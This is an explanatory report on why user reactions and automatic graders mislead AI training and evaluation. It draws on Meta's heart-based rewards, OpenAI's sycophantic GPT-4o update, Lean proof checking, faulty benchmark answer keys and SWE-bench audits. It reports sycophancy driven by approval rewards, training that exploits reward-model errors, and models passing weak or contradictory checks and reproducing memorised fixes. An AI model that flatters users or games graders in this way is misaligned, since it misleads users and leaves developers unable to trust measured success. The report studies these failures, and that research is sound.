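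Users are most likely to notice obvious failures, such as a model stopping halfway through a job, and less likely to notice a security flaw. The faulty Linux security fixes described earlier mostly went undiscovered for 50 to 200 days, whereas Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. A beginner may keep code that hides an error message because the program now seems to work. Problems may also fall on a colleague who has to maintain the code later and whose reaction never reaches the model. With several releases a day, each change may be too small for anyone to notice, even if the model gets steadily worse over a month.

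### Hearts, thumbs and A/B tests at Meta

Reactions are harder to interpret in conversation than in code, because conversation is more open-ended. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to reward a chatbot during training.

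In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on heart reactions received 28% more of them. Users normally gave hearts to 0.1% of messages, so this was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts. The replies became more positive and bubbly, and too much weight on hearts could produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often end a conversation with a heart. The helpfulness and safety scores fell. The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, which users seldom reward.

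Across ten chatbot versions, the grader's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. A grader can predict reactions this accurately without being a valid measure of whether replies are good. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, but this may be because people who like a product from the start both give hearts and return.

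*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a later Meta project that used reactions more cautiously. Meta wanted people to use AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more often and for longer. It ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, but such a test measures a whole version and can't identify which replies were good, so it can't directly supply a reward for each reply. Meta instead trained one set of models to predict labellers' preferences and another to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a new message within ten minutes.

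The predicted reactions turned out to be unsuitable as a direct reward:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, which favoured long replies over questions.
- They tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The share of positive reactions varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict reactions from the activity without assessing the reply.
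- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta therefore based the main reward on labellers' preferences, and used predicted reactions only to help choose replies for the model to copy. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased use. The exception was version 12, which reduced use per active user by 2.9% in the A/B test. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that training has exploited the reward model's errors.

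A/B tests can also mislead when they measure only the people who stay. When Meta measures how much people use the characters, it leaves out anyone who didn't use them during the test. Suppose half of the users send ten messages and half send two, for an average of six. If a new version drives away everyone in the second group, the average among the rest rises to ten. Meta also measures how regularly everyone in the test uses the product, and that figure would fall.

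### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the ratings.

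A hypothetical example shows how adding a reward based on users' thumbs ratings can favor flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

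The new version generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the test that should have caught the training's mistakes.

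OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Measuring for longer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since a person may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it agrees with them. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that a ChatGPT version called HH did best in A/B tests because users came back more often, though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. Warm messages from users are ambiguous too. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025),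 a reprint of the investigation, OpenAI's leaders had received emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

The episode gives Cursor's argument some support, since a full release revealed within days what the tests had missed. But users had approved of the same model in the A/B test, so their reactions don't reliably reveal problems.

### Do users know what helped them?

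Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how well programmers who time their own work can judge AI's effect on it, in a study for METR titled *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed AI tools for 136 tasks and forbade them for 110. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with models from Anthropic.

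Tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not generally bad at judging time. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to guess the time saved. A record of the code they accepted would not have revealed the slowdown either. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI wrote, and such a record leaves out the time they spent prompting, waiting and checking the code they rejected. Many kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be a real benefit even though AI didn't speed them up as they believed.

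The slowdown applied to early-2025 tools in large projects that the developers knew very well, and it is probably out of date. A follow-up by METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, starting in August 2025. The ten who had taken part before took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

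METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore lacked many of the cases where AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

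A separate survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) shows that people's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on what they are asked. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but on three questions about the value of their work, the median estimated increase was between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. METR had no measured results to compare with these answers.

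### Approval, continued use and benefit

A thumbs-up shows approval, and a return visit shows continued use. Benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the product, which no reaction records. Common signals can be wrong in both directions:

| Signal | When a bad answer scores well | When a good answer scores badly |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | It flatters the user | It rightly refuses a request |
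| Another message soon afterwards | The user has to ask again | It settles the question |
| Edit stays in the code | Nobody examines it | The user's plans change |
| User returns the next day | The user enjoys being agreed with | It solves the problem for good |

A user's follow-up message contains more information than a click, but it isn't always a better label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the content of these messages, such as requests for clarification. This improved their performance on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

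The benefit of an edit is harder to measure when its effects appear late. If Cursor waited 30 days to see whether an edit caused a fault, it could release 144 newer versions during the wait, and the result would apply to a model that nobody used any more. Training on older data can also be less effective. In one of Meta's A/B tests, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations increased usage by 10.6% more than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished job instead of a single edit.

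Privacy rules also limit what developers can learn. Meta filters out conversations with identifying details before labellers or models see them. This protects users, but it probably removes more conversations about medical letters or family disputes than about film recommendations. To find out months later whether advice worked, the company would have to link a conversation to what happened afterwards in the user's life, which many users would reasonably refuse.

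The reactions that remain come disproportionately from certain people and situations. On Meta's chatbot, hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied with an answer, but only 1% of them rate it, compared with 4% of the dissatisfied. The company receives 6 positive ratings and 16 negative ones, so an answer that most people liked appears to have 27% approval. Meta limits each AI character to 3% of the conversations in its training data so that popular characters don't dominate, but this can't recover the opinions of people who never react or have stopped using the product.

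A company could reduce this bias by choosing conversations at random and paying the users to report some weeks later what happened. A tenant could then say whether the landlord returned a deposit after receiving a letter the chatbot wrote, but not whether the landlord would have returned it anyway. To find that out, the company would have to offer the chatbot's help to a randomly chosen group of tenants and compare them with the others.

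## How accurate are automatic checks in mathematics and programming?

An automatic checker applies the same test every time, so it avoids much of the ambiguity in users' reactions. It can still give the wrong mark, because people chose in advance what it checks answers against. In mathematics this is a formal statement of a theorem or a stored answer, and in programming it is usually a set of tests.

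### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest of these checks is formal proof, in which a computer verifies every step down to the basic rules of logic. According to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, mathematicians mostly write these proofs in the programming language Lean. They can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labour. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

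On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he considers the proof far too long for any human to check. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), whose zeros (the values of s for which ζ(s) = 0) are closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

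if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

No computer can confirm that this line means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. For instance, the condition s ≠ 1 looks odd because the zeta function ordinarily has no value at 1. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1, and the condition excludes that point from the theorem. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, and in this case there is good reason to. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published an account of the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Specialists in Lean and number theory had also vetted it.

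Computers can do most of the remaining checks. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid. A changed definition could easily go unnoticed in 17 million lines, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the code proves the intended statement. Volunteers wrote a file containing only the statement and relying only on Mathlib, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

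Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (basic assumptions), so the code doesn't assume what it should prove. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

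The kernel, the small program that checks the steps, could itself have a bug. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. One accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes and comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made a false proof appear valid. A list of the proof's axioms exposed the bug, and Lean's developers fixed it within days.

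A checker can also fail to accept a correct proof. Five of the 175,187 files in Alpöge's library exceeded one checker's limit on computing steps but passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Such errors are easy to notice and correct.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A mistake in the statement is harder to detect. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

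A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The theorem would then be trivially true because it applied to no numbers, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof.

Many statements are much harder to read than the Riemann hypothesis. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. In the author's view, the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition would probably have made such a long proof fail somewhere, but formal proof is supposed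 to make informal arguments like this unnecessary.

Code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open mathematical problems. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but anyone who recorded "has Lean code" as "main theorem verified" would mislabel these papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours. None of the three had Lean code.

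This matters for training because developers need far more formal problems than specialists can vet, and a model that translates them from ordinary mathematics will make mistakes. A statement that is far too easy does little harm, since the model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt. A subtle contradiction between a problem's assumptions is worse, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. A model that finds one gets the full reward without solving the intended problem, and training then encourages it to look for such contradictions.

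### Exam questions with a stored answer

Most mathematical and scientific questions for models come with an answer key instead of a formal statement. A program compares the model's final answer with the key but doesn't check the reasoning, so any mistake in the key becomes a mistake in the label.

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the 2,500 very difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of these agents and independent experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the audit found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

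The way the organisers chose the questions was probably part of the cause. They tested each one on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This removes easy questions but keeps those with a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions and 5% have a wrong key. If models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions and never match a wrong key, the filter leaves 1,900 sound questions and all 500 with a wrong key. The share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%.

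Human review could have caught these errors, but experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. The exam's organisers estimated an error rate of 18% in their own check, or 25% under a different review procedure.

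Another team later reviewed all 2,500 questions. It confirmed 668 without changes, confirmed 1,143 after correcting them, and marked 689 as uncertain. A correction didn't always mean the answer had been wrong. After the corrections, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or answer had been faulty.

In training, a wrong answer key often just wastes computing power, because no attempt matches it and the model learns nothing. The damage is greater if an attempt does match. If ten of 16 attempts give the true answer and one gives the wrong answer in the key, training strongly reinforces the wrong answer and slightly discourages the ten correct ones.

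### Turning a repaired bug into a coding task

Programmers can fix most bugs in several ways, so a program can't check a patch by comparing it with a stored answer. Developers instead use tests from a project's own history. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this works in SWE-bench, a collection of coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, first released in 2023.

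Each task in the benchmark comes from a problem report and the change a programmer made to resolve it. The model receives the report and the code as it was just before that change, but not the programmer's fix or the tests that came with it. The model's patch must pass these hidden tests as well as the project's older ones.

The setup has to prevent the model from looking up the answer. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that comes after the problem report and blocks network access. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example because a test needs the internet. On such tasks, a good patch could fail for reasons unrelated to its code.

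A deeper problem is that programmers wrote the tests to confirm their own bug fixes, which they may have discussed at length with colleagues. The tests can depend on decisions from those discussions that do not appear in the original bug report. OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such tests when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems, with three developers on each, and kept 500. Epoch AI previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks had errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

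### OpenAI's audits of its recommended benchmarks

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

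In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task was to add variable types to the diagrams that a tool draws of code. The hidden tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared only in the programmer's own fix. A model that added the feature correctly but gave the function another name would fail every test.

In another 26, the tests checked for something the report did not mention. For example, one report described a mathematical function that missed a solution to an equation. The programmer had fixed two other problems at the same time, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the reported problem but failed on the other two. The remaining seven had various other faults.

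The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not include the other 362 tasks in this audit. Those tasks might have tests that pass bad patches, a fault that is hard to find by studying failures. Even this minimum is large compared with the roughly 96 tasks left unsolved by the best model, which had reached 80.9%.

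Models sometimes passed the faulty tasks for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the report did not explicitly request, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording for some tasks, so its training data had probably included that material. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer and more realistic tasks.

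It later audited that set too. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two groups then examined them:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
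- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they looked at the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI describes four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What is wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify | A good patch fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer | A good patch fails |
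| Low-coverage tests | The tests don't fully check the requested feature | An incomplete patch passes |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt suggests the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | A patch that follows the prompt fails |

The engineers and agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and agents for 4.1%. To find a missing test, a reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that would pass, whereas overly strict tests produce failed attempts that the reviewer can examine. The agents may therefore have missed more of the faults that cause false positives, which do more harm in training than false negatives. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter did not select, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

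OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. If about 70% are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could have passed them because the tests were too weak, because it guessed an unstated requirement or because it had seen the solution, and its score includes these passes along with successful work.

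### How far maintainers disagree with the tests

OpenAI's reviewers looked for faults in the tasks. In the March 2026 study described earlier, METR instead asked four maintainers to judge 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

On average, the share of the models' patches that passed the tests was 24 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would have merged. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

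Maintainers might have rejected many good patches over minor style issues. To check, METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being ready. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so small objections cannot explain most of the gap.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches and accepted them more readily, which would make the agents look worse.

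METR lists other limits besides the artificial setting and the agents' single attempts. The study covers part of one benchmark, and all the agents used the same software setup. To make up for the missing automatic tools, METR told maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them not to demand new tests. The newest model studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to current models. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but this largely disappeared when it considered only models that were the best available when released.

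### Why METR found so few good patches that failed

METR and OpenAI both studied SWE-bench Verified, but they seem to disagree about how often its tests reject correct solutions. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI found serious faults in most of the 138 tasks it audited.

Much of the difference comes from the samples. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to be the reason. METR looked at 31 failing patches from three projects and pooled models as old as mid-2024. Older models also failed many tasks with good tests, so a smaller share of their failures would be caused by faulty tests. One in 27 is also a very imprecise estimate, since the true rate could be as high as 19%.

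The two studies also used different standards. OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, even if no model had written one. METR counted a false negative only if a maintainer would have merged the patch. If a patch fixed the bug but failed the tests because of a function's name, and its code was too untidy to merge, it would count against the tests in OpenAI's audit but not in METR's study. Maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, so METR's standard probably also excluded a good number of working patches that had failed them.

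METR's low figure therefore doesn't show that the tests were sound, and OpenAI's high one doesn't show that most failures on the benchmark were unfair. As models improve, however, they solve more of the sound tasks, so faulty tasks make up a growing share of their failures. An unchanged benchmark or training set can therefore become less accurate for strong models.

### Why small grader errors matter more on hard tasks

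The share of a grader's passed attempts that are right depends on how often the model succeeds, as well as on the grader's error rate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks it gets right 2% of the time, and the grader passes every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. The grader passes 20 right attempts and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of the attempts it passes are right. If the model succeeds half the time, the same grader passes 500 right attempts and 25 wrong ones, so 95% are right.

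In general, if a share p of attempts are right, and the grader passes a share s of the right attempts and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of passes that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

With a grader that never fails a right attempt (s = 1), this gives:

| Attempts that are right | 1% of wrong attempts pass | 5% of wrong attempts pass | 20% of wrong attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 29% | 9% |
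| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

If overly strict tests also fail half of the right attempts, the share of passes that are right falls from 29% to 17%. Even if the grader passes every right attempt, keeping that share at nine in ten means it can pass at most about one in 440 wrong attempts when the model succeeds 2% of the time, or one in nine when the model succeeds half the time.

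A grader that works well on moderately difficult tasks may therefore be useless on tasks near the 2–3% minimum pass rate that some buyers of training data accept. False positives also count towards that minimum. In the first example, the measured pass rate is 6.9%, but the model solves the task correctly only 2% of the time.

The harm from wrong attempts that pass depends on why they pass. If a test occasionally passes a wrong patch at random, the same kind of patch will usually fail next time. Correct attempts still earn much more reward on average, so training on enough attempts can favour them. Low-coverage tests produce a more systematic error, because a patch that handles only the tested cases passes every time and earns the same reward as a complete fix.

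Suppose all 49 wrong passes in the example are of this repeatable kind, and training makes all passing attempts more common by the same factor until none fail. A developer who tracked only the pass rate would see it rise from 6.9% to 100%, but the true success rate would rise only from 2% to 29%. Real training is less regular, and incomplete fixes may be easier to learn than complete ones, which would make the final true success rate even lower.

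Formal proof is so useful for hard problems because a sound checker, given the right statement, accepts almost no wrong proofs. Even if a model finds a proof only once in 10,000 attempts, the developer can trust that one. Programming tests are rarely this reliable, but adding more can help. In the example, a second set of tests that catches 90% of the wrong solutions that passed the first set would raise the share of passing solutions that are correct from 29% to 80%. The second set has to cover cases the first missed, which is less likely if the same person writes both from the same reading of the problem.

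A developer can also have people or a model judge read the attempts that pass, though a model judge makes errors of its own. Only 69 of the 1,000 attempts would need reading, and the 49 wrong ones among them would show which tests to add.

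## How far do expert judges agree, and does agreement mean they are right?

People have to judge work that no program can fully check, such as medical advice or a slide presentation. Developers often defend these judgements by reporting how often two experts agree. But agreement measures reliability, not validity, because two experts can agree and both be wrong.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

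Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even if the graders barely distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers, each passes 80, and they agree on 78:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 69 | 11 |
| First grader fails | 11 | 9 |

If each had passed 80% at random, they would both pass 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

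κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This kappa is low because the second grader failed only nine of the 20 answers the first grader failed, as the table shows. If each grader had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 78% agreement would give a kappa of 0.56.

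Kappa can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three people sorted Danish test questions into two categories. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, and pairs agreed on 89% on average, yet a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.25. These figures imply that about 92% of the labels fell in one category. Chance agreement was therefore about 85%, so a few disagreements were enough to make kappa low. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88. For the two invented graders, AC1 would be 0.68. A single coefficient therefore means little without the pass rate. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) also recommends reporting margins of error and the pattern of disagreements.

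### Why do doctors disagree about a chatbot's answer?

HealthBench is a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases. Each case combines one conversation, one answer and one criterion. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is a little under 0.4.

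Most of the variation in verdicts (81.8%) depends on the individual case. Another 15.8% comes from the criterion, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Just 2.4% comes from the physician, which means that few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

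Only part of that 81.8% is disagreement. The statistical model has no separate term for how good each answer is, so the figure also includes differences that both physicians recognise, as when one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't. The physicians' verdicts differ 22% of the time, and this disagreement contributes 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18 in verdicts, or about 60%.

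Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of it. Neither the medical specialty nor the length of the answer made a clear difference. A model that used such surface features predicted disagreement only slightly better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.58). The most useful clue came from another group of physicians, who had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

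| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often where medicine is unsettled than elsewhere, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should state the uncertainty. They disagreed twice as often when the conversation lacked relevant information. If a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's age, two doctors may assume different ages. But these two kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

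Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent in their own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at borderline breast biopsies and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement would disappear if each physician were consistent. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends such repeat tests and finds that researchers who label text very rarely report them.

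### Separate groups of doctors in China

In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of physicians judged the same answers by 11 models to 250 Chinese medical cases. They judged each answer against 30 criteria, which gave 82,500 matched verdicts. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, who are still in specialist training. The second had 45, mostly more senior.

The study measures agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met". A verdict's F1 is twice the number of times both groups gave it, divided by the number of times each group gave it, added together. The invented graders would score 0.86 on passes and 0.45 on fails, for a macro-F1 of 0.66. The two groups of physicians averaged 0.77, ranging from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the answers. They often differed over plausible answers that left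 something important implicit, such as when the patient should go to an emergency department.

Agreement among HealthBench's physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across topics. The Chinese figures are higher, but the comparison doesn't show that Chinese doctors agree more. The criteria were different, and each Chinese group included people who checked the labels.

*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of physicians with three model judges on one model's answers to 200 real consultations from JD Health, a Chinese online hospital. Agreement (AC1) was 0.81 to 0.83 between the panel and each model judge, and 0.87 to 0.89 between the model judges. But the panel gave the answers an average score of 59.5 out of 100, while the model judges' averages were between 49.3 and 52.7. Agreement alone can't show whether the doctors were too generous or the models too strict. In *ClinConsensus*,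 GPT-5.1 also judged fewer of the criteria to be met (37%) than the two groups of physicians did (51% and 54%).

### How GDPval compares professional work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whole pieces of work, whereas medical criteria break an answer into small yes-or-no questions. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and had them turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, a golf club concierge has to write an illustrated guide to managing reservations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

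Every task went through at least three reviews. A general reviewer checked that it met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the files provided. A third reviewer then worked with the author until the task met the required standard.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with the human's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess, because Grok's work occasionally included its name and other models' work had a recognisable style. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. A later *GDPval* poster, from 2026, puts the best result at about 74%.

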